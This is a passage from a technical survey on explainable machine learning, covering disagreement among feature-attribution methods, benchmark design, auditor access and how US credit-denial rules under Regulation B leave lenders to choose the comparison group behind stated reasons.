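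Three other kinds of evidence have been proposed. The first is disagreement among equally good models. If 30 of 100 retrained models would approve the applicant and 70 would refuse, a randomly chosen model has at least about a 30 percent chance of being wrong about this person. However, that probability applies only before anyone knows the chosen model's decision. If refusal is correct, the 30 models that approve are wrong, and a lender whose model refused made no mistake. Disagreement is therefore a good reason to review a decision, but it doesn't show that the decision is wrong.

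Incorrect data are stronger evidence. If the lender recorded a debt that the applicant had already paid off, and the model approves the application with the correct figure, the lender has no basis for the refusal unless it doubts its own model. To check this, the applicant needs to see the recorded data and query the model with corrected values.

The third kind is relevant information that the model does not consider, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that using additional information does not cause ideal models to make more mistakes on average. This doesn't guarantee a better decision in every case. The lender also usually has no model that can use the new information, so the applicant has to persuade a person.

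### What each level of access allows

None of this evidence comes from the explanation alone. How much an auditor can establish depends mainly on what the provider makes available.

| Access | What the auditor can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Past decisions and explanations | Whether rules that cover many people match the decisions | Whether rules that cover few people do, and what changing one feature would do |
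| Free queries | Whether a particular change alters a decision, and whether an interventional attribution follows from the stated comparison | Whether the answers come from the model in use, and whether some untested combination of changes matters |
| Weights | Exact gradients and, for small models, proof that a feature could not have changed a decision | Whether the lender uses these weights, and why it chose these features |
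| Training data and code | Which features act as proxies, and how often retrained models decide differently | Which comparison the explanation should use |

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should have free queries at a minimum. Queries do not expose the provider's code or data, the same tests work for different kinds of models, and the auditor can try cases that have not yet occurred. Cen and Alur add that queries cannot reveal the developers' intentions or whether they followed good practice.

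*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues for giving auditors more than query access. With the weights, an auditor can search more effectively for inputs that make the model fail, and can examine its internal workings. Documentation, code and training data help the auditor scrutinize how the developers built the model and design more targeted tests. An auditor checking attributions also needs the data to tell whether the lender's reference distribution resembles its actual applicants.

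*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes protocols in which the model's owner runs most of the evaluations needed to support a statistical claim, such as an error rate on generated test cases, and the auditor checks a much smaller number. These protocols could reduce the auditor's work in large audits, but the auditor still has to specify which property of the model to test.

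## Experiments and interviews on disagreement between methods

An auditor who has specified a question still has to choose a method, and wants to know which is most often right. Nobody knows the right answer for real data, so researchers create artificial problems in which they decide beforehand which features matter.

### Simulated data with known drivers

*Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post by Cickovic and Serafino on a blog for Bank of England staff, describes a large simulation using two artificial data sets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The features were independent in one data set and mildly correlated in the other, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20. In both, the target was a weighted sum of the features plus noise.

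The researchers trained a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting model and a neural network. They ranked the features by SHAP, LIME, partial dependence (how the average prediction changes with one feature) and permutation importance (how much shuffling one feature's values reduces accuracy). Over 500 runs, they compared these rankings of the top ten features with the ranking by true weights.

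With independent features, the rank correlation was close to 1. With correlated features, the medians were typically between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs gave negative values. For scale, moving the most important of ten features to sixth place gives a correlation of 0.82 if the others stay in order, and moving it to last place gives 0.45. In many runs, one of the three strongest drivers fell far down the ranking or out of the top ten, while features with little or no weight rose into the top ten.

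Cickovic and Serafino conclude that the methods can obscure what drives a model's behavior. But they scored the rankings against the process that generated the data, which may differ from what the fitted models learned. Suppose the target depends only on income, but a random forest also uses the debt ratio because it is correlated with income. A method that correctly reported the forest's use of the debt ratio would get a lower score. The simulation therefore does not show whether a low score arises because the model differs from the process or because the method misdescribes the model.

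The linear regression is an exception because, with 50,000 rows, it should recover the true weights almost exactly. All four methods should then rank features by weight times spread, and any fall in agreement for this model must have another cause, such as features that vary by different amounts. The other three models can shift credit between correlated features more freely.

The simulation therefore provides another reason not to use one model's attributions to learn what causes defaults in a population. It provides much weaker evidence about whether SHAP correctly describes how a particular lender's model treated a particular applicant.

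Cickovic and Serafino suggest grouping correlated features and reporting one figure per group. This would help because shifts in credit within a group would no longer change the report, although someone has to choose the groups. They also mention observational SHAP values as a theoretical remedy that takes too much computation for routine use. In this simulation, observational values would probably do worse even if they were easy to compute, because they would also give credit to correlated features whose weight is zero.

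### What the benchmarks count as correct

Katakam (2026) scored explanations of individual predictions instead of overall rankings in *AGOP-IxG*. Katakam, who works at the credit company Credit Karma, trained neural networks on three tasks created for the benchmark, each with 20 features, of which only five or six mattered. The benchmark compared four common methods with Katakam's own, AGOP-IxG, which multiplies each feature's deviation from its average by a gradient, after filtering out directions in which the model's gradients are usually small.

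The average rank correlations with the "true" attributions were:

| Method | Linear task | Nonlinear task | Interaction task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Input times gradient | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| LIME | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

AGOP-IxG led on this measure, but LIME was slightly better at finding the most important features in the linear task, and SHAP matched AGOP-IxG at this in the nonlinear task. Katakam also tested the methods on real income and credit card default data by replacing each method's top features with their averages, retraining the model and measuring the loss of accuracy. Integrated Gradients did best on the income data and LIME on the credit data. AGOP-IxG came last on the income data, but the differences were tiny.

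The results on the artificial tasks depend on how Katakam defined a feature's true attribution, which was the feature's value times the gradient of the true class score. In the nonlinear task, one class has the score $\sin(x_0) + x_1^2$. With a baseline of zero, the Shapley value of $x_0$ is $\sin(x_0)$, which reaches its maximum of 1 at $x_0 = \pi/2$. The gradient of the sine is zero at that point, so the benchmark sets the true attribution to zero and would count an exact Shapley value as an error. AGOP-IxG also multiplies values by gradients, so the definition suits it.

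Katakam also measured the share of credit that each method assigned to irrelevant features. It was 16 to 50 percent for SHAP and 7 to 40 percent for AGOP-IxG. But in the two harder tasks, the networks fitted their training labels perfectly, including the labels that noise had altered, and they may well have used the irrelevant features to do so. If so, crediting these features could be correct, and a filter that removes this credit could hide part of what the model does.

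Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, avoid this problem by measuring true importance on the trained model. They alter one part of the input and record how much the output changes. In their tabular dataset, which has three features with evenly spaced levels, a feature's true importance is the change in output when that feature falls by one level. On a score of similarity to the true importances, where 1 is perfect, the plain gradient got 0.98, Integrated Gradients 0.64, SHAP 0.60 and LIME 0.56.

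The gradient almost by definition measures the effect of a fall of one small level, so its near-perfect score is expected. Integrated Gradients and SHAP used a baseline of zero, so their scores are lower partly because they measure the effect of a different change, and their attributions are not necessarily wrong.

The ranking of methods changed with the data and the measure. For silhouettes of artificial birds, the researchers defined the true importance of a wing as the change in output when they removed it. They had trained the model on birds with missing parts, so the altered pictures resembled its training data. All six methods had low similarity to the true importance, with scores from 0.29 to 0.38. LIME came last on this measure but first on another, which tests whether important pixels receive higher attributions than random ones. On time series, RISE, which masks random stretches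 of the input, did best with a score of 0.52, while SHAP scored 0.007.

An auditor can use such benchmarks to rule out methods that fail, but first has to check that the benchmark tests what the auditor needs to find out.

### Planted features in images and text

In a well-known success for attribution methods, LRP was applied to a model that distinguished horses from cars. It highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common in one class, which seemed to reveal that the model relied on the watermark. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether highlighting a watermark is evidence that a model relies on it.

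The researchers trained networks on three versions of a set of 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. In the first, a faint watermark appeared on 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats. In the second, it appeared on half of each, and in the third it never appeared. The networks trained on the first version learned to use the watermark to identify dogs. They had a 92 percent chance of rating a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat when the watermark was distributed as in training, but a 79 percent chance when it was equally common on both animals.

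All five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in all three kinds of network. Pixels in the watermark's area got about twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about the average when it was not. The presence of the watermark explained 45 to 67 percent of the variation in these pixels' relative importance, while whether the network had learned from informative or uninformative watermarks explained at most 3 percent.

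These maps may be right about the networks. A network that has never seen a watermark may well react to one, and accuracy did fall somewhat when these networks classified marked photographs. But an auditor can't use the highlighting to determine whether the network learned a shortcut. The fall from 92 to 79 percent does show this, and measuring it requires no attribution.

Clark and colleagues then reversed the color coding, so that high numbers meant dark pixels, and trained new networks. The pictures looked the same, and the new networks were about as accurate as the old ones. But Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark, and Integrated Gradients usually did too. The researchers conclude that these methods respond strongly to raw pixel values. The baseline probably explains much of this. If the baseline is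 zero, a bright watermark is far from it under the usual coding but close to it under the reversed coding.

Another benchmark, XAI-TRIS, places Tetris shapes in noisy images. The pixels of the shape count as the true explanation, according to *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025). *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) reports that attribution methods do not highlight the shapes consistently, and that simple edge detectors that ignore the model sometimes do better.

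Some versions of XAI-TRIS contain "suppressor" pixels, which complicate the scoring. Suppose one pixel contains part of the shape plus noise, and a background pixel contains the same noise alone. A good model subtracts the second from the first to remove the noise. The background pixel alone contains no information about the shape, so the benchmark counts any credit for it as a false positive. But an auditor who wants to know which pixels the model uses would need that pixel to get credit.

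For text, Sarpong and Commey describe a test by Bastings and others that avoids this ambiguity. The experimenter inserts words that give away the correct label, confirms that the trained model relies on them, and then checks whether an attribution method ranks them near the top. The confirmation step establishes what the model uses, which a human-chosen list of important words cannot do.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested attributions inside GPT-2 Small, an early language model, using pairs of sentences with a known difference. They attributed the model's judgment of a sentence's sentiment to 32,768 internal features that a separate network had extracted. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the attributions scored 0.79 at locating sentiment that the researchers had inserted, but only 0.52 at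 locating sentiment they had deleted. Deleting a word tends to leave the matching features inactive. If they are also inactive in the baseline, they get no credit, just as black pixels get none with a black baseline.

*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) tested six attribution methods on two classifiers, partly with meaningless sequences of periods and commas. Even on these sequences, some methods systematically favored particular symbols or positions, and these biases depended on the method, the model and the random seed. A bias toward early positions might come from the classifier itself, so such a test cannot always show whether the method causes the bias.

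When a model generates text, a single method can also produce two different attribution maps for the same answer. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) explains that the words a model has already written are inputs to its next word and may rightly get much of the credit for it. But a user who asks which part of the prompt led to the answer learns little from that credit.

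### Repeated explanations of one decision

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), by a team that overlaps with the one that sorted ages into ranges, studies how much explanations differ between runs of the same method, SHAP. In its opening example, a model trained on German credit data rates an applicant as high risk. One SHAP run gives savings, employment history and the length of the loan as the main factors. Another run on the same model gives the checking account, existing credit lines and credit history.

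The experiment uses two random seeds to separate the sources of variation. The model seed $s_m$ controls training and the explainer seed $s_e$ controls the computation of SHAP values, so an explanation is $\phi(x; s_m, s_e)$. Changing only $s_m$ shows how much explanations vary between trained models. Changing only $s_e$ shows how much they vary for one fixed model, mainly because SHAP compares the applicant with a different random sample of 50 or 100 people from the training data.

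Hwang and colleagues tested six types of model on three data sets. For German credit (988 people) and diabetes (392 people), most of the variation came from training. For US census data on the incomes of 45,960 people, most came from the computation. They attribute this partly to the many dimensions of the census data, but that data set has only 8 features, compared with 16 for German credit. A more likely explanation is that the larger data set made the trained models more alike, leaving the computation as the main source of variation.

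The two kinds of variation have different remedies. Variation from training can reflect real differences between models, as in the survey of 77 data sets. Variation from the computation is easier to reduce. With 8 features, the software can evaluate every set of features, so almost all the remaining variation comes from the choice of the 100 people. Each run correctly compares the applicant with a slightly different group. Using 10,000 people would reduce the random error to about a tenth of its current size. A provider could also publish a fixed reference sample so that anyone can reproduce its explanations. The study did not test larger samples, which its authors acknowledge as a limitation.

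How much instability the team found depended on how they measured it. A common measure is the straight-line distance between two lists of attributions. Suppose two SHAP runs for one applicant give these results, in points:

| Feature | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | −20.0 | −20.0 |
| Job | −5.2 | −4.9 |
| Loan length | −5.1 | −5.0 |
| Age | −5.0 | −5.1 |
| Purpose | −4.9 | −5.2 |

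A lender that reports the top three features would name savings, job and loan length after the first run, and savings, purpose and age after the second, even though the distance of only 0.45 points makes the explanation look stable. The Jaccard distance measures how much the two lists differ as 1 minus the share of all listed features that appear in both, which is $1 - 1/5 = 0.8$ here.

The German credit data showed this pattern, with one dominant feature followed by several of nearly equal importance. In the census data, even the top features varied enough to change places. When the model was confident, giving a probability above 90 or below 10 percent, the attributions varied less, but they were also smaller, so small changes could still reorder them.

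Hwang and colleagues report that the Jaccard distances often approached the level of a "randomized baseline". They built this baseline by moderately shuffling one shared ranking, and they chose the amount of shuffling to match the variation they had observed. With 8 features, the baseline's average distance is about 0.4, compared with 0.74 for two unrelated rankings. A value near the baseline therefore means that two runs usually share at least two of their top three features. The top three are far from arbitrary, but the variation is still a problem for a lender that has to give reasons.

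### How data scientists deal with disagreement

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) were the first to measure how often practitioners encounter conflicting explanations. They interviewed 25 data scientists who used methods such as LIME and SHAP at US technology and finance companies. Of the 25, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 (84 percent) had often found that the methods disagreed.

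The researchers interviewed only regular users of these tools, so the 84 percent figure does not describe data scientists in general. Because the sample was small, the figure for similar users could also be anywhere from about 64 to 95 percent. The interviews show that people who compare methods are familiar with disagreement between them, but not how large the disagreement is or which method is right.

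The interviewees cared about the top features, their order and whether each counted for or against the outcome. All but one said that the numbers themselves are not comparable between methods. The researchers turned these concerns into six measures. Suppose one method gives the refused applicant −13 for debt, −7 for income and −2 for credit history, and another gives −8, −9 and +1. The measures for these three features are:

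| Measure | What it counts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Top features that appear in both lists | 3/3 |
| Rank agreement | Those that also have the same rank | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Those that also have the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Those with the same rank and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the order of chosen features | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of chosen features in the same order | 2/3 |

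Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four kinds of data. For a network trained on COMPAS data about criminal defendants, feature agreement was fairly high, but this means little because the data have only seven features. Any two top-five lists must share at least three features, and unrelated rankings would share 71 percent of their top five on average. The stricter measures showed more disagreement, and 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants. Disagreement was generally greater for German credit data, which have 20 features.

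Disagreement was severe for news articles. For most pairs of methods, fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words had the same rank. For photographs, disagreement depended on whether the methods scored regions or individual pixels. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and SHAP, which divided each picture into a few regions, and 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored every pixel.

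The researchers increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing, so random error is unlikely to explain these results. On COMPAS data, the plain gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed closely with input times gradient, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The first pair measures how sensitive the output is to each feature, and the second multiplies that sensitivity by the feature's value or its distance from a baseline.

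Krishna and colleagues suggest that methods disagree more on complex models because each fails to find the true explanation in its own way. This may be part of the reason, but the methods also disagreed about logistic regressions, where all of them are easy to compute accurately. Agreement between methods doesn't show that they are right, either. When Bilodeau and colleagues compared SHAP and Integrated Gradients with the model's actual behavior, both did about as well as guessing in almost all tests.

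For a separate online study, the researchers recruited about 25 people, half of them from universities, and showed each one five pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose which explanation to rely on or said it depended. They chose SHAP in 67 percent of the cases where it was an option, and input times gradient in 7 percent.

A third of the reasons participants gave concerned the method's theory or how recently it had appeared. In another 32 percent, participants favored the explanation that better matched their intuition, and in 23 percent, they considered LIME and SHAP well suited to tabular data. None of these reasons involves testing the model. Choosing by intuition is especially risky in an audit, because the explanation that looks wrong may be the one that reveals a fault.

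Fourteen participants said they had met such disagreements in their own work. Seven followed personal rules, such as using a favorite method or the one with the best documentation. Five had no way to resolve the disagreements, and two used a measure of how well the explanation fits the model. The paper's often-repeated finding that 86 percent rely on arbitrary rules or don't know what to do is therefore based on 12 of these 14 people. In the reported answers, no participant mentioned choosing a method by the question it answers.

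### Whether any version helps people decide

A provider might still prefer one Shapley version if people make better decisions with it. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, by researchers at the University of Porto and the fraud-detection company Feedzai, tested this with 37 participants, including five professional fraud analysts. The participants completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five data sets on health, credit, income and card fraud. For each case, they saw the model's score and usually a chart of the four largest attributions, with short sentences describing them. They decided whether the case was a risk, then stated how confident they were and whether the explanation was clear.

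The researchers compared eight versions of the explanation that differ in what replaces the absent features, and included cases without an explanation. They estimated odds ratios adjusted for case difficulty and participant experience. The ratios for accuracy and confidence compare each version to having no explanation, while those for clarity compare it to the average version.

| What replaces absent features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
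|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Averages | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Random values from a fixed range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Values from a random case (interventional) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Values drawn separately for each feature | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Values from similar cases (observational) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Values from an altered case with the desired outcome | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
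| Values from cases with scores in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No version had a statistically clear effect on accuracy, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that explanations make no difference. If people were right 80 percent of the time without an explanation, the 95 percent interval for accuracy with the highest-estimate version would run from about 77 to 87 percent. The study could easily have missed an improvement of a few points, which could be valuable to a fraud department.

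Several versions made people more confident, especially the observational version, the altered cases and the averages. The paper warns of automation bias, or trusting a machine's advice too much. Greater confidence without greater accuracy is a reason for concern, but it doesn't by itself show that explanations made participants follow wrong scores more often.

To produce explanations quickly, the researchers trained neural networks to approximate each version. The networks' top feature was correct 80 to 90 percent of the time for most versions, but only 63 percent of the time for the observational version and 53 percent for the altered cases. These two versions raised confidence the most but were computed least accurately, and participants had no way to notice the errors.

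Common technical scores for explanations often conflict with each other, and they did not predict which explanations participants found clear. Participants were less confident with explanations that concentrate the credit on a few features, although these are supposed to be easier to understand. The version that compares a case with others in a chosen score range had the most concentrated attributions and did best on one test of faithfulness, yet participants found it confusing.

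Only five of the 37 participants reviewed fraud for a living, and the task was to judge whether a case was risky. An auditor has to judge whether the model treated the case properly, and an explanation that doesn't help people assess risk might still help with that.

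## Credit denials: how lenders and the law choose the comparison

A US lender has to give reasons when it refuses credit, a duty Congress added to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976. The lender must send an adverse action notice, a letter that either states its main reasons or tells applicants that they have a right to them. Choosing the main reasons means choosing what to compare the applicant with, and the law leaves much of that choice to the lender.

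### What a notice has to contain

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets out the detailed rules under the Act in Regulation B (*12 CFR Part 1002*). The regulation defines adverse action to include refusing credit on roughly the terms requested, refusing to raise a credit limit and, in many cases, closing a customer's account. The reasons given must be specific and include the principal ones, according to the passage reproduced by BankersOnline. Telling applicants that they missed the qualifying score is not enough.

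The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires that the reasons a lender gives for a denial "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out any principal reason. If the age of a car was one, the lender has to list it even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. No rule fixes the number of reasons, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant.

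The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. It can list "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short. But it has to explain its own decision, so it can't just pass on the key factors behind a credit bureau's score. If one fact, such as a bankruptcy, triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must name that fact, which it can identify without feature attribution.

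### Two comparisons in one rule

The CFPB describes two compliant methods for picking reasons from a credit score, but does not prescribe a method. Both select the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below an average. One uses the average for "applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the minimum passing score", and the other uses the average for all applicants.

Suppose a lender adds up points for income, debt and credit history, and an applicant needs 150 to pass. In this market, applicants who barely pass tend to have low incomes but little debt. The lender denies an applicant with 120 points.

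| Factor | Applicant | Average near the passing score | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 50 | 10 | 80 | 40 |
| Debt | 35 | 62 | 27 | 50 | 15 |
| Credit history | 45 | 40 | −5 | 55 | 10 |
| Total | 120 | 152 | 32 | 185 | 65 |

This applicant's main problem is debt if the lender compares them with people who barely passed, but income if it compares them with all applicants. The second comparison also makes credit history a possible reason for the denial. The lender could base its notice on either comparison, because the CFPB accepts both methods.

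For a scorecard like this one, which only adds points, each shortfall is the factor's interventional Shapley value with the sign reversed. The official interpretation therefore allows either of two reference distributions. Comparing the applicant with the near-passing group helps explain why the lender refused this applicant and approved others. The group of all applicants includes people the lender refused, so a comparison with it shows how the applicant differs from a typical one.

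The interpretation also accepts "any other method that produces results substantially similar to either of these methods". Since the two methods can produce different main reasons, a lender has considerable freedom in how it meets this test.

The test is also harder to apply to complex models. A model built from hundreds of decision trees has no separate points for income and debt, so the lender needs an attribution method to produce them. In circulars from 2022 and 2023, the CFPB said that lenders who use complex algorithms must still give accurate reasons. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega report in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the agency withdrew both circulars in 2025, along with much of its other guidance. The CFPB (2025) argued in its withdrawal notice that its guidance had often departed from the statutes and burdened companies without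 formal rulemaking. The duty to give accurate reasons did not change, because it comes from the Act and the regulation.

### One applicant and two groups of approved borrowers

A lender that compares refused applicants with people who just passed must still choose which of them to use. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measured how much this choice matters. They simulated credit bureau records with six groups of features: revolving credit (such as credit cards), late payments, age of the credit file, recent applications for credit, installment loans and public records. They trained a gradient-boosted model on 100,000 records to predict default, and set a cutoff that refused the riskiest 20 percent.

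They explained each refusal with Baseline Shapley, using approved applicants as baselines and the log odds of default as the output. They always replaced a whole group of features at once, such as a person's credit limit, balance and utilization (the share of the limit in use), because changing one alone would create an impossible record. With six groups, each baseline takes 64 model runs, and the final attribution is the average over 50 baselines.

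All the baselines came from applicants who had narrowly passed. One policy used 50 of them chosen at random. The other used the 50 most similar to the refused applicant, with similarity measured by how often the model's trees placed both people in the same final group.

Switching between these baseline policies changed the leading reason for 32 percent of refused applicants. The model's errors had a much smaller effect. When Sudjianto and Burakov kept the baselines fixed and replaced the trained model with the true formula behind the simulated data, the leading reason changed for only about 7 percent.

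One refused applicant shows the effect. This person has an account at least 90 days past due, uses 53 percent of a credit limit of about $30,800, and opened their oldest account more than 24 years ago. A positive contribution means the feature group makes the applicant look riskier than the approved applicants.

| | Applicant | Random near-passing applicants | Similar near-passing applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
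| Average utilization | 53% | 53% | 27% |
| Any account 30 or more days late | yes | 54% | 100% |
| Average number of accounts 90 or more days late | 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Contribution of late payments | | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Contribution of revolving credit | | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Contribution of file age | | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| Total gap in log odds | | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The total gap is nearly the same in both comparisons: the applicant's estimated odds of default are almost six times those of the approved group. The random group uses as much of its available credit as the applicant does, so revolving credit can't explain the gap. Late payments account for most of it, because few people in that group have been as far behind as the applicant. Everyone in the similar group has paid late, so late payments explain less. But these people use only half as much of their credit as the applicant does, so revolving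 credit becomes the leading reason.

In the simulation's formula, utilization $u$ adds $3.6u + u^2$ to the log odds of default for someone with an old file and a seriously late account. Raising utilization from 27 to 53 percent therefore adds about 1.1 to the log odds, which is close to the whole contribution of revolving credit in the second comparison. Against the random group, utilization gets almost no attribution, for the same reason that black pixels get none against a black baseline.

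The two notices would list different reasons, as well as putting them in a different order. With the random group, revolving credit counts slightly in the applicant's favor, so the notice would omit it and give the age of the credit file as the second reason. In this simulation, a new file lowers the risk for people who use a lot of their credit, so this applicant's 24-year history counts against them. But a notice that cited "length of credit history" would probably lead the applicant to believe that the history was too short.

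The applicant would also have no reason to pay down a card balance, although cutting utilization to 27 percent would close almost two thirds of the gap with either group.

Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because it showed the largest shift of its kind. The leading reason changed from late payments to revolving credit for 11 percent of refused applicants, and the other way for 5 percent. The records were also simulated, so the figures for a real lender could be higher or lower.

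Regulation B doesn't settle which group to use. The random sample is closer to the wording of the official interpretation, which describes an average over near-passing applicants in general. The similar group gives a closer comparison, but using it tends to hide any problem the applicant shares with the group, which may be the most serious one in the record. It is also hard to call two policies "substantially similar" when they produce different leading reasons in a third of cases.

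Sudjianto and Burakov propose a separate measure, conditional weight of evidence, that does not use approved applicants. It is the change in the log odds of default when one group of features is added to everything else already known. Suppose 10 percent of people who match the applicant on all other features default, and 20 percent of those who also match on card use do. The odds rise by a factor of 2.25, so the conditional weight of evidence for revolving credit is $\log 2.25 = 0.81$.

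For the applicant in the table, the true values are 2.01 for late payments and 1.05 for revolving credit, so both are bad signs. The measure describes the risk of default in a population, not the model's score, and Sudjianto and Burakov state that it is not a reason for a notice. A lender could still use it as a check, in this case to see that the random comparison had given no weight to a factor that matters.

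But it also depends on a population. Lenders normally have repayment data only for people they approved. In the simulation, using approved borrowers instead of all applicants as the population raised the measure for refused applicants by an average of 0.54 for revolving credit and 0.74 for late payments.

### Tests of faithfulness can disagree too

A lender might hope to choose between two notices by testing which is more faithful, meaning which describes the model's behavior more accurately. Shanklin and colleagues show that common tests of faithfulness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. They use three tests, in which $s(x)$ is the model's score in favor of the decision:

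- Infidelity checks whether the attributions $\phi$ predict how the score changes when the input changes by $I$. It is the average squared error, $\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)])^2\bigr]$, so lower is better.
- Sufficiency keeps only the top-ranked features and measures how far the score falls. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness removes the top-ranked features and measures how far the score falls. Higher is better.

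In their example, four yes-or-no features together give a score of 20. Removing them one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The infidelity test here also removes one feature at a time, and the other two tests use the top two features of each explanation.

| Explanation | Attributions | Top two features | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
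| B | (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Explanation A ranks first on infidelity and C last, their order is reversed on comprehensiveness, and B ranks first on sufficiency. A exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature. But the first two features do little on their own, giving a score of only 1. A therefore has the worst sufficiency, and C has the best comprehensiveness because removing the third and fourth features leaves the same two.

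The example proves that the tests can give conflicting results without any of them being wrong, even for a model whose score never falls when a feature is added. It does not show how often they conflict for real lending models.

To make the differences visible, Shanklin and colleagues write each test in three parts:

$$\text{Faith}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\bigl[\ell(\omega; s)\bigr].$$

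The distribution $\nu$ determines which altered inputs $\omega$ to compare with the original. The rule $\ell$ determines which response from the model counts in favor of the explanation $e$, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the results into one number. For example, comprehensiveness removes the named features and rewards a large fall in the score, while sufficiency removes all the other features and rewards a small fall. Infidelity tries many changes, penalizes wrong predictions and takes the average.

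Shanklin and colleagues fit eight published tests into this form. They conclude that each test checks a different claim, so the tests can't be ranked as better or worse measures of one quantity. A notice that lists debt and income could mean that the refusal depended on them, or that they were enough to cause it whatever the rest of the application contained. The lender has to decide which it is claiming before a test can show whether the claim is true. The framework doesn't make that decision, but it prevents a lender from reporting a high "faithfulness" score without disclosing what the test compared.

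### Which of a bank's choices the law supports

Shanklin and colleagues apply this framework to a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed in 2022, and for which the bank later sought a patent. Sudjianto was one of its inventors. The procedure has three steps:

1. Group related features into factors that make sense as reasons, such as several measures of credit history.
2. Use Baseline Shapley to divide the difference in log odds between the applicant and an approved reference profile among the factors.
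3. Report the factors with the largest contributions.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to a faithfulness test. Suppose the lender repeatedly switches sets of the applicant's factors to the reference values, choosing the sets with suitable weights. The procedure picks the notice whose named factors correlate best with the resulting falls in the score. In this form, the procedure depends on the reference profile and on how it treats factors that act together, and both choices need justification.

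The law's purposes give some guidance on which reference to use. A notice explains why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving them, which favors a reference that would be approved. Congress also wanted notices to show applicants where they fell short, which favors a reference close to the cutoff over one far above it. The near-passing method in the official interpretation fits both aims. The Wells Fargo researchers considered a reference on the cutoff, but their worked example uses a profile at the favorable 75th percentile of every feature. Few real applicants may match that profile, and one could fall well short of it on a factor that would not have prevented approval.

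This is a good argument for preferring near-passing applicants, but the official interpretation also accepts a comparison with all applicants. Sudjianto and Burakov's results show that even a lender that accepts the argument can get different leading reasons from comparisons with applicants "close to the cutoff".

The law gives less guidance on factors that act together. Suppose a short credit history and high utilization raise the log odds of default by 4, but only in combination. Late payments independently raise them by 3, and recent credit applications by 2.5. Baseline Shapley splits the 4 equally, giving history and utilization 2 each, so a notice with two reasons would name late payments and credit applications. Yet correcting either the history or the utilization alone would lower the log odds by 4, more than correcting either named factor. If the utilization figure were wrong, the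 notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by what each would change on its own doesn't solve the problem. If a penalty of 4 applied when either factor was bad, and both were bad, fixing only one would change nothing, so neither would count as a reason. Shanklin and colleagues therefore leave the question open. In their example, a lender could avoid the difficulty by listing all four factors, which the official interpretation allows. The difficulty remains for models with so many factors that some have to be left out.

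The law's purposes can also conflict. Besides informing applicants, Congress wanted to deter discrimination by making lenders reveal the grounds for their decisions. Deterrence requires a notice to mention a factor that the model used even if the applicant cannot change it. Matching the reference to the applicant's age, as Sundararajan and Najmi suggested, would hide any use of age.

### The right to an explanation in the European Union

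European law gives people a right to an explanation but does not specify a comparison. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. According to the Vienna court that later handled the case, this information suggested she was creditworthy, although the assessment had found that she was not.

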